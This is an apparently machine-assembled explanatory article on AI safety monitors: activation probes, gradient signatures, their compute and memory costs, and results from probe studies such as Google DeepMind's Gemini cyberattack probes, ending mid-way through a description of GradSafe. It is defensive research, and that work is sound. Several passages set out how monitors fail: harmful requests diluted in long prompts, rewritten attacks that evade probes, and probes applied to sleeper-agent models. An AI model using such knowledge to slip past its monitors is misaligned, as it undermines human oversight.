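# Safety monitoring signals that need activations or gradients, and the access they require

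## What a monitor can read inside a language model, and what it costs

A large language model is a program that predicts text by computing a probability for every possible next fragment of a passage. To generate text, software picks one fragment, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. Companies that offer these models to the public also use software called monitors to check the traffic for unsafe behaviour, such as a user seeking help with a weapon or a model deceiving its user. A monitor gives each exchange a risk score. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor blocks the reply or sends the exchange to a person for review.

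A text monitor is a separate language model or classifier that works only from the visible prompt, reasoning or response. Other monitors use numbers inside the model that never appear in its text. A probe is a small classifier developers train on the model's internal activations to predict a label such as "harmful". A gradient signature is a stored direction typical of harmful prompts, which a monitor compares with new prompts. Gradient attribution estimates how much each piece of the input, or each internal component, contributed to an output. An influence estimate is a prediction of how the model would behave if its developer had removed one training example or given it more weight.

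Training a probe requires gradients, but using it requires only activations, which the model computes anyway. Each use of gradient signatures, gradient attribution or influence estimates normally requires an additional computation, the backward pass.

### One prompt, forward and back

A user might send the prompt "How do I pick a lock?" to a model with 70 billion weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up each token's vector in a table. This vector is called the token's input embedding, and in a model of this size it might be 8,192 numbers long.

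The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, say 80 of them. Each layer does two things. An attention step mixes information between tokens: every token takes a weighted sum over itself and the tokens before it, and the weights in that sum are the attention scores. A feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. The vectors that come out are the layer's activations. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

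p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

The logarithm of p(i) is the log-probability of token i. One forward pass covers every step from the lookup to the probabilities. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the user sees 500 tokens, while the 80 layers produce about a billion activation values, even counting only one vector per token per layer.

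To run a backward pass, someone must first choose a single number that depends on the model's output. This is usually a loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit some target text. The standard loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the model gave to the target's tokens. The target can be text the model didn't write, such as a stock reply chosen by the monitor's builder. The backward pass then works back through the layers and computes a gradient for each quantity along the way, which is the rate at which the chosen number would change if that quantity changed slightly.

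A network with a single weight shows the mechanics. Let the weight be w = 3, the input x = 2 and the output y = wx = 6, and let the loss be (y − 10)², which is 16. The loss changes with y at a rate of 2(y − 10) = −8. Its gradient with respect to the weight is that rate times the input, −8 × 2 = −16, and its gradient with respect to the input is the same rate times the weight, −8 × 3 = −24. Raising w to 3.01 does lower the loss by about 0.16. Real layers do the same with matrices. For a layer that computes y = Wx, and with a bar marking the gradient of the loss, the two formulas are

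W̄ = ȳxᵀ and x̄ = Wᵀȳ.

Computing a layer's weight gradient requires the layer's stored input x, while computing the gradient passed down to the layer below requires only the weights. This is much of the reason some methods require more resources than others.

Weight gradients have one entry for every weight, 70 billion in the example, summed over all the tokens in the text. Gradient signatures and influence estimates usually start from them. Activation gradients have one entry for every activation, so they stay separate for each token and layer, which helps identify which internal components mattered. Backpropagating all the way to the input gives gradients with respect to the input embeddings. Methods that attribute an output to input tokens use these gradients because a word like "lock" is discrete, while its embedding is a vector that can change by any amount. All gradients are local,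 meaning they describe the effect of a small change, and the effect of deleting a token or component can be quite different.

### Live monitors, audits and how to grade them

A runtime monitor scores live traffic, either while the user waits or shortly afterwards. In an audit, the auditor studies a model offline on prompts they have chosen, and can spend hours on a computation that a runtime monitor must finish in a fraction of a second. A signal that is too slow for runtime monitoring can therefore still be practical for an audit.

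The signals an evaluator can compute also depend on its access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator query the model and see its outputs, sometimes with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited views of the internals, such as log-probabilities, input embeddings or activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including gradients. Probes therefore need at least grey-box access, and gradient methods need white-box access. Not all grey-box access is enough for probes, because a developer can grant a form of it by returning log-probabilities, which a probe cannot use. Influence estimates also need the training data, which the paper classes as information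 about the model, separate from access to it.

A developer can provide white-box access without handing over the weights. It can compute gradients on its own servers and return the results through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs send requests to the model.

Studies of monitors often report two measures of quality. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags at a given threshold. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. At a threshold of 0.65, the monitor flags one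 of the two harmful prompts and one of the three harmless ones, so its false positive rate is 1/3.

AUROC needs no threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but it can overstate how well a monitor would work on live traffic. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 90 of the 100 at a false positive rate of 1 percent also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If it caught the same 90 at a rate of 0.1 percent, about one flag in twelve would be correct. Two monitors with nearly equal AUROCs can perform very differently at the low false positive rates needed to detect a rare harm.

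### Counting operations

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A forward pass uses each weight in about one addition and one multiplication per token, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set out this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study of how performance grows with model size, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses it.

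The backward pass takes about 4N more operations. Each weight matrix is used in two products, one for the weight gradient W̄ and one for the input gradient x̄, and each is as large as the single product in the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the total of 6N this way. Epoch AI, a research group, checked the two-to-one ratio of backward to forward computation with a profiler on several kinds of network and found that the first layer is a regular exception. Its ratio is one to one, because nothing below it needs a gradient in training. A monitor that needs gradients for the input embeddings does not get this small saving.

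For the 70-billion-weight model, 2N is 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500 then give these figures:

| What runs | Operations | Relative to serving |
|---|---|---|
| Serving the exchange (1,500 tokens forward) | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| Linear probe on one layer, every token, during serving | 2.5 × 10⁷ | about one ten-millionth |
| Separate forward pass over the prompt | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.67 |
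| Separate forward and backward pass over the prompt | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2 |
| Separate forward and backward pass over the whole exchange | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ | 3 |

A linear probe multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers in an activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the results. This takes about 16,000 operations per token, compared with 140 billion for the model itself. The probe adds this little compute only when it runs inside the serving pass. If the serving software does not expose its activations, someone has to run the text through a model again, which takes as much compute as any other forward pass.

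The 2N rule leaves out the attention step's comparison of every token with every other, which adds only about 2 percent more operations for 1,500 tokens. That share grows with length. How To Scale Your Model puts the point where the comparison takes as many operations as everything else at around 64,000 tokens for a model of about this width, so a monitor for long agent transcripts has to account for it. Many recent models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the weights. For those models, N in the operation count means the weights that a token uses, though memory still has to hold all of the weights.

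Operation counts also predict running time only roughly. When a model is served, it first processes all the prompt tokens in parallel (prefill), at a speed limited mainly by arithmetic. It then produces the answer one token at a time (decode), and the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. A replay can process the finished text in parallel, as prefill does, so its operations run faster than those of decoding, and doubling the operations doesn't necessarily double the time. The backward pass can also take less time than its operation count suggests. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, timed one layer of a 22-billion-weight model at 7.7 milliseconds forward and 11.9 backward, a ratio of about 1.5.

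Their training runs used Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs) and reached between 41.5 and 56.3 percent of the chip's peak of 312 trillion operations per second. At half that peak, a full forward and backward pass over 10,000 exchanges of 1,500 tokens takes about 11 GPU-hours, a negligible expense for most audits. A live service that ran a forward and backward pass over each of a million 1,000-token prompts a day would need about 31 of these GPUs running continuously for the monitor alone.

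### Memory

During ordinary serving, the software can discard a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, except for the keys and values, which are vectors that the attention step needs again for later tokens. For the example prompt, these take up about 1.3 gigabytes (GB) at one byte per number. A backward pass works from the last layer back toward the first and needs the stored inputs of every layer along the way, so the software has to keep far more data.

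Korthikanti and colleagues worked out how much. With two-byte numbers, one layer needs

sbh(34 + 5as/h) bytes,

where s is the number of tokens, b the number of texts processed together, h the width of the vectors and a the number of attention heads, the parallel units within the attention step. For one 1,000-token prompt, a width of 8,192, 64 heads and 80 layers, that comes to about 48 GB. More than half is the second term, which belongs to the attention scores and the steps around them. Software can recompute that part cheaply when the backward pass needs it, and about 22 GB remain. The formula runs slightly high for a monitor, because it includes bookkeeping for dropout, a technique that serves only in training.

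Recomputing more activations saves more memory. If the software keeps only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, the example needs 1.3 GB. Korthikanti and colleagues found that this approach increased run times by 30 to 40 percent.

The weight gradient is harder to shrink. It has one entry per model weight, so for a 70-billion-weight model it takes 140 GB at two bytes per entry, as much as the model itself and more than an 80 GB A100 can hold. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* puts the hardware for full fine-tuning at roughly ten times what generating text takes. A monitor needs less than that because it never updates the weights, so it doesn't have to store the running averages that training keeps for each one. It can also save memory by comparing each layer's gradient with a stored reference, keeping only the resulting number and discarding the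 gradient, though the reference takes up memory too.

Batching also makes weight gradients harder to use for monitoring. Serving software gains much of its speed by processing tokens from many users in one pass, and the ordinary backward pass sums the weight gradients from everything in the batch. A monitor cannot use that sum to score one user's prompt, so it must either process exchanges one at a time or keep a separate gradient for each. Activation gradients avoid this problem because each token has its own.

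### Gradients for part of the model

A monitor can skip the weight gradients and compute only activation gradients, which removes one of the two products in the backward pass. For the example prompt, this reduces the total from 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices, likewise skips the frozen weights' gradients. Thinking Machines calculates that a forward and backward pass with LoRA takes slightly more than two thirds of the usual operations. Skipping weight gradients also reduces memory use, because computing the activation gradient x̄ = Wᵀȳ does not require the stored input. *FlexLLM* (2024), a system that fine-tunes and serves a model on the same GPUs, discards the activations needed only for the frozen weights' gradients and cuts the memory overhead of such fine-tuning by up to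 a factor of eight.

A monitor can also save compute and memory by stopping the backward pass early. If it needs weight gradients for only the last 8 of the model's 80 layers, the backward pass covers a tenth of the model and takes about 2.8 × 10¹³ operations over the prompt, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for a full pass. Stored activations drop from 22 GB to about 2 GB, and the gradient from 140 GB to 14 GB. A separate forward pass, if the monitor needs one, still takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, five times as many as the shortened backward pass.

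The amount of computation saved depends on where the chosen layers sit. To reach the first 8 layers, the backward pass must propagate activation gradients through the 72 layers above them, which takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, more than half of a full backward pass. Gradients for the input embeddings always require going back through every layer. The saving is therefore largest for the last layers, and methods that need gradients from lower layers save less.

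### Serving software

Most of these estimates assume that the software running the model can output activations or run a backward pass, but it usually was not designed to do either. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models. As recently as March 2026, *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which presents a plug-in that adds this access, noted that the standard package offered no way to read or change internal states. vLLM has since added a feature for extracting them, but according to Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, its documented method saves activations only for prompt tokens. A probe that monitors the answer as it is generated also needs activations for the generated tokens.

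Reading activations can slow a server far more than a probe's arithmetic alone would. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in from the UK AI Security Institute's code repository, made generation about 20 percent slower when it extracted one layer's activations for every token from a 30-billion-weight model. The plug-in copies the activations to the computer's main memory and compresses them there, which probably explains much of the slowdown. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) compiles the monitoring code into the forward pass, so that intermediate results stay on the GPU, and reports negligible overhead. A probe's overhead therefore depends largely on how the monitoring is implemented. Attention scores are harder to extract, because fast attention code computes them in small blocks and never writes them to the GPU's main memory. Blum and colleagues had to write a new version of that code to get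 them out.

A backward pass requires a bigger change. Balmau, Banka and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* that standard tools cannot directly differentiate a model as vLLM serves it, because the specialised routines for attention, experts and communication between GPUs produce only outputs, keep no intermediate results and have no backward counterpart. The straightforward fix is to load a second, trainable copy of the model. In their tests with a 30-billion-weight model, the copy took up another 15 GB on each GPU, memory that could otherwise have held users' keys and values.

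Two recent systems avoid the copy. *DeltaServe* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) attaches hooks that save activations during the normal forward pass. A separate process on the same GPU runs the backward pass and yields whenever new requests arrive. Balmau and colleagues built a compiler that derives the backward pass from the serving code and cuts it into pieces short enough to run while one GPU waits for another. In 50 of 63 test workloads, 90th-percentile response times stayed within 10 percent of those for serving alone.

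Both systems do LoRA fine-tuning, which can wait for idle time, and neither computes safety scores. Their methods should also work for a monitor that computes gradients on a sample of traffic after the fact. Checking every prompt before the answer begins is much harder, because the idle time that Balmau and colleagues use is 8 to 13 percent of prefill time, and a full backward pass over a prompt takes longer than the prefill itself.

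## Risk scores from probes on activations

A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a risk score from one token's activation:

s = wᵀx + b

Here x is the activation at one chosen layer, w holds the learned coefficients and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) converts s into a number between 0 and 1, which the monitor compares with its threshold. For the 70-billion-weight example model, the probe consists of 8,192 coefficients and b.

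### Why a probe needs no backward pass

It is easy to confuse probes with gradient-based monitors, because developers usually train them by gradient descent. To build one, a developer runs labelled prompts through the language model, saves the activations and searches for values of w and b that predict the labels. Let y be 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one, and let p = σ(s) be the probe's prediction. The usual loss is −ln p for a harmful prompt and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. In both cases its gradient with respect to w is

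(p − y)x.

If a harmful prompt has activation x = (2, −1) and a probe has w = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0, the score is 0.5 and the prediction is 0.62. The gradient is then −0.38 × (2, −1), or about (−0.76, 0.38). Subtracting it from w gives (1.26, 0.12), which raises the prediction for the same prompt to 0.92.

This calculation treats the activation as fixed data, so training a probe needs no backward pass through the language model. A finished probe needs no gradients at all. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) recommend saving the activations to disk once. They could then train their probes on much smaller hardware than a production Gemini model needs.

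Some probes don't need gradient descent. The developer subtracts the average activation of the harmless examples from that of the harmful ones and uses the difference as w. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues used such a direction on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave harmfully only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, writes that the direction detected the trigger, and that such directions worked across sleeper agents built from the same base model but not across different base models. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a probe built this way barely distinguished a hostile model nicknamed the Fanatic from an honest one.

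The alternative to a probe is to ask a language model whether an exchange is harmful. Tillman and Mossing (2025) studied activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They point out that asking a model takes additional forward passes but often requires only a description of the task, while a probe may need a lot of labelled training data.

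### Combining the tokens

Every token has its own activation, so a probe for whole prompts needs a rule for combining them into one score. A mean-pooled linear probe takes the average over all n tokens:

f(X) = (1/n) Σ wᵀx(j)

Averaging token scores can cause the monitor to miss a short harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score 4 each, every other token scores −1, and the monitor flags any prompt with an average above 0. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is (80 − 20)/40 = 1.5, so the monitor flags it. If the user pastes the same request into a document, making a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (80 − 9,980)/10,000 = −0.99, so the monitor doesn't flag it.

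An attention probe learns which tokens to count most. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small neural network first transforms each activation into a shorter vector y(j). Each of several "heads" then has two learned vectors, a query q that sets a token's weight and a value v that sets its score:

head score = Σ exp(qᵀy(j)) vᵀy(j) / Σ exp(qᵀy(j))

The probe adds up the scores of its heads. The software can update the result with each new token of an answer, without starting again, by keeping running totals of the numerator and the denominator. If qᵀy is 5 for the harmful tokens in the example and 0 for the rest, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one. This weighting delays the dilution, but enough harmless text will still outweigh the request.

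MultiMax, an architecture that Kramár and colleagues introduced, replaces the weighted average with each head's single highest token score:

f(X) = Σ over heads of max over j of vᵀy(j)

A rolling-window probe averages the scores within every stretch of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, used plain averages. Kramár and colleagues weight the tokens within each window by attention, with a(j) = exp(qᵀy(j)):

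f(X) = max over t of [Σ a(j) vᵀy(j) / Σ a(j)], with j running over the ten tokens that end at t

That is the formula for one head. For the harmful request in the example, one head of each type would give these scores:

| Pooling rule | 40 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.97 | 0.15 | −0.86 |
| MultiMax | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rolling window of ten | 4 | 4 | 4 |

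Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because each additional token is another chance for a harmless token to score highly by accident. Suppose each token has a one-in-a-million chance of this, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 500 tokens then has about a 0.05 percent chance of setting off a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens has about a 59 percent chance. A rolling window reduces this risk because several neighbouring tokens have to score highly together.

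### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They monitored only the input, using activations from the model's middle layer. These prompts are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work. For example, a student who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software flaw uses much the same vocabulary as an attacker.

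The listed training mixture has 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The test data are deliberately different and much broader, and include 33,132 ordinary coding prompts, harmless security questions written to look suspicious, multi-turn attacks and 17,108 prompts made with known jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safety training). They also include very long prompts that place a question among whole code repositories, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. The training data for the standard probes included none of these long prompts.

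To choose thresholds, the team weighted errors by how much they would matter to the service. A false alarm on ordinary traffic got a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a suspicious-looking security question 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic got the largest weight because attacks are rare there. The team used the same weights to combine the results on all the test sets into one overall error. For each architecture, they trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data.

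| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
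| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The older designs performed much worse on long prompts than on short ones. The mean-pooled probe caught most short attacks but missed nearly all the long ones, and ordinary attention helped only a little. MultiMax caught almost every long attack but flagged about one in 13 long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82 percent of them. The rolling-window attention probe had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments because it beat the older designs by a statistically significant margin. One variant had a slightly lower overall error, but they didn't choose it because its error bars were far larger.

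Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. An automated search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code and tested about 2,500 designs, also found architectures that rely on maxima. The best had an overall error of 2.53 percent. However, ordinary attention probes did slightly better than MultiMax on public datasets whose training and test examples came from the same source.

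Kramár and colleagues' selected probe comes close to the larger prompted Gemini models at a tiny fraction of the cost, but it does not clearly outperform them. They write in a caption that their probes outperform language models at more than 10,000 times lower cost. In their main results, however, Flash and Pro both have lower overall errors than the selected probe, which beats only Flash-Lite. The ranking depends on how heavily the metric weights missed attacks. An earlier version gave a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5. With thresholds chosen for that version, the selected probe had an error of 0.88 percent, compared with 0.94 for Pro and 1.32 for Flash. But at those thresholds the probe missed 17 percent of short attacks while Flash missed 9 percent, and the team raised the weight because too many attacks were getting through.

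That fraction is larger than a plain linear probe's one ten-millionth of serving compute because these probes first run every activation through a small network. With 8,192-number activations and the team's layer width of 100, this step would take about 1.6 million operations per token, or about 1/85,000 of what a 70-billion-weight model takes.

The study's best result came from a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and sends the rest to a prompted Gemini model. With Flash as the second stage, deferring about 8 percent of cases (the main text's figure; an appendix gives about 3 percent) produced a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean deferring about 2 percent of prompts of average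 length. The confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Every monitor in the study is still vulnerable to determined attackers. The selected probe missed 42 percent of attacks that a language model had rewritten to avoid detection, while Pro missed 34 percent and Flash 21 percent. The probe also missed 26 percent of multi-turn attacks, a type with only 41 training examples. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Their findings nevertheless informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic also uses probes in its classifier system.

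### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect high-stakes interactions, a broader category than attacks. An interaction is high-stakes if the text indicates that it could lead to significant harm, which covers a patient asking for medical advice as well as someone planning a crime. A flag from these probes is a reason to look more closely, and often the right response is to help the user carefully.

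The researchers trained their probes entirely on synthetic text. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages for each in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-count classifier could label from telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial". The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

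McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six outside datasets that looked quite different from the training text, including medical records, mental-health posts, conversations with tool use and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. The best probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, similar to language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion weights. But at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. Neither is good enough to block users automatically. For a first stage, they suggest a much looser threshold, with false positive rates of perhaps 20 to 40 percent, because a false alarm there leads only to some extra computation.

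By the team's count, an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion weights takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, nearly a million times as many, hence the difference of six orders of magnitude. The comparison assumes that the service is already running the 70-billion-weight model and can extract its activations without overhead, which vLLM-Lens could not do.

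Probes that used every token did best here, and even a plain average did nearly as well as attention. Rules based on a maximum generally did worse, the reverse of the Gemini result. Whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole text, while a request for an attack can occupy one sentence in a million tokens. The best pooling rule depends on how the evidence is spread through the text, so a developer has to test it on the kind of traffic the monitor will handle.

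Adding as few as 32 real labelled examples from the target setting improved the probes significantly, and with more examples they outperformed Llama-3.3-70B prompted for the same task. The team also tested a cascade that sends the cases nearest the median probe score to a language model and averages the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, the cascade performed as well as that model alone while using it on only 40 percent of cases.

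GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well merely by reproducing GPT-4o's classification of what is high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues checked some labels by hand and found substantial agreement. On the mental-health posts, the probes did worse than nearly all the language-model monitors. Because attackers can manipulate a model's activations to mislead a probe, the team recommends probes only as one layer of a larger defence.

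### Topic or harm

In one of the team's handwritten tests, someone had picked up a food delivery through the emergency exit and wondered if that was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but changed its classification to low-stakes when the team deleted the word "emergency". A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. If the harmful examples are mostly about weapons and hacking while the harmless ones are about recipes and essays, the probe can separate them by topic alone.

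In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B that had almost perfect accuracy on the originals wrongly flagged 79 percent of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. When the team rephrased those rewrites to remove the typical phrasing as well, the probe classified 96 percent of them correctly. It had largely learned to recognise how such requests usually begin. Single words also caused false positives, at rates of 40 to 80 percent on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

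*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses a harder test, pairing each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in similar form, such as adapting malware for an attack and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Schwarz trained mean-difference probes for five models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 everyday instructions, and set each threshold to catch about 95 percent of harmful requests. AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999 on broad test data, but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. On those pairs, the probes still caught at least 94 percent of the harmful requests, but they also blocked between 69 percent and 99 percent of the legitimate ones, with one Llama probe blocking 69 of the 70.

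Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher 83 to 93 percent of the time, but that is not enough for a monitor that applies one threshold to all requests. Suppose a harmful malware request scores 0.8 and its harmless counterpart, from a malware analyst, scores 0.7, while a harmful fraud request scores 0.5 and its counterpart 0.4. Both pairs are ordered correctly, but any threshold low enough to catch the fraud request also blocks the analyst. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds on the matched pairs, the two error rates averaged 23 to 33 percent.

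The same probes rarely blocked anything in XSTest, a widely used set of harmless prompts with alarming words. A probe that passes a test for trigger words may therefore still fail to tell an attacker from an analyst. When Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs, they could make this distinction in all three models he tried. The information was in the activations, but the original probes had not learned to use it from their training data. Developers can thus improve a probe by collecting harmless examples close to the harm they want to detect, as Kramár and colleagues did with their security questions. Changing how the probe combines tokens may also help. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that most probes flagged harmless strategy questions about Plague Inc., a game in which players spread a virus, while a method that uses more of the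 surrounding context classified them correctly.

A probe cannot identify the user or show whether they have permission. If an authorised tester and a criminal send the same words to the same model, the activations and the score will be the same.

### Scores that fall on unseen datasets

Developers often test a probe on held-out examples from the same datasets it was trained on, which makes the task too easy. Many safety datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so anything that reveals which dataset a prompt came from, such as the layout of an email, also reveals its label.

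Wang and colleagues found the most severe failures. One of their probes for Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5 percent accurate on data like its training data but detected only 29 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, another standard collection. A probe for Gemma-3-27B fell from 99.4 percent to zero. These are close to worst cases, because each probe learned from a single harmful dataset. The accuracies also depend on one fixed threshold, so some of the loss may come from scores shifting up or down together, which a new threshold could partly correct.

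*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a broader test that avoids both limitations. Fomin combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 examples, trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. A classifier could identify the source dataset from the raw activations 89 percent of the time, so the shortcut was available. Seven standard methods for making classifiers generalise better changed the results by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, too little to offset the drop.

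Fomin's 0.912 is almost the same as the figure McKenzie and colleagues describe as robust generalisation. The tasks differ, but the two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that well-trained probes rank unseen cases fairly well, but much less well than their benchmark scores suggest. Averages also hide large differences between datasets, and results on the same dataset can vary between models. On InjecAgent, a set of malicious instructions hidden in tool output, Fomin's probe for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 percent of the attacks, while his probe for a small Qwen model caught none.

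A change to the input that adds little computation can recover some of the loss. Tillman and Mossing found that probes generalised better when the researchers gave the model a description of the monitoring task before taking the activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message, and apply the probe at the end of that instruction. The software then discards the instruction and generates the answer as usual, so monitoring adds about 29 tokens and does not require processing the prompt again. On datasets absent from training, this raised the AUROC by up to about 4 points. On Llama and Gemma models, asking for a meaningless label, A or B, worked about as well as asking for "malicious" or "benign", though naming the real categories helped at strict thresholds. The benefit also held for attention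 and MultiMax probes.

### Reusing a probe on a new model

Developers update their models often, and an update changes the activations a probe depends on. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a version fine-tuned to follow instructions and one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Even so, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, the source of the training prompts, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from other sources.

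The geometry helps explain why such large rotations did so little damage. A linear probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along w. At 30 degrees the cosine is 0.87, so rotation alone would leave most of the separation along the old direction. The probes on the reasoning models kept 88 to 98 percent of it. An auditor may therefore be able to reuse a probe across closely related models, but would still need to check the threshold on each one. Reuse does not correct a probe's original errors. Tsatsos's probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

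## Detecting harmful prompts from the gradients they produce

A probe classifies a prompt by the activations it produces, while a gradient signature uses the change in the model's weights that would make a particular reply more likely. Making a safety-trained model more willing to agree to a harmful request would require weakening its tendency to refuse. If different harmful requests require similar weight changes, a monitor can store the shared direction of those changes and compare new prompts' gradients with it.

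*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector built on this idea. The detector uses the chat version of Meta's Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion weights, and only four reference prompts. One harmful prompt asks for fake news about China, and the other asks for a pornographic story in the style of a known jailbreak. The two harmless prompts ask for a cake recipe and a story about pets.

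### How GradSafe builds and uses a signature

GradSafe pairs each reference prompt with the reply "Sure", whether or not the model would really answer that way. The loss is

L = −ln p("Sure" | prompt),

and a backward pass gives its gradient for every weight. The software then cuts the gradient of each weight matrix into its rows and its columns, which makes 2,498,560 slices for this model. For each slice i, it averages the gradients from the two harmful prompts into a reference r(i). It compares each prompt's own gradient g(i) with that reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

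cos(g, r) = gᵀr / (|g| |r|)

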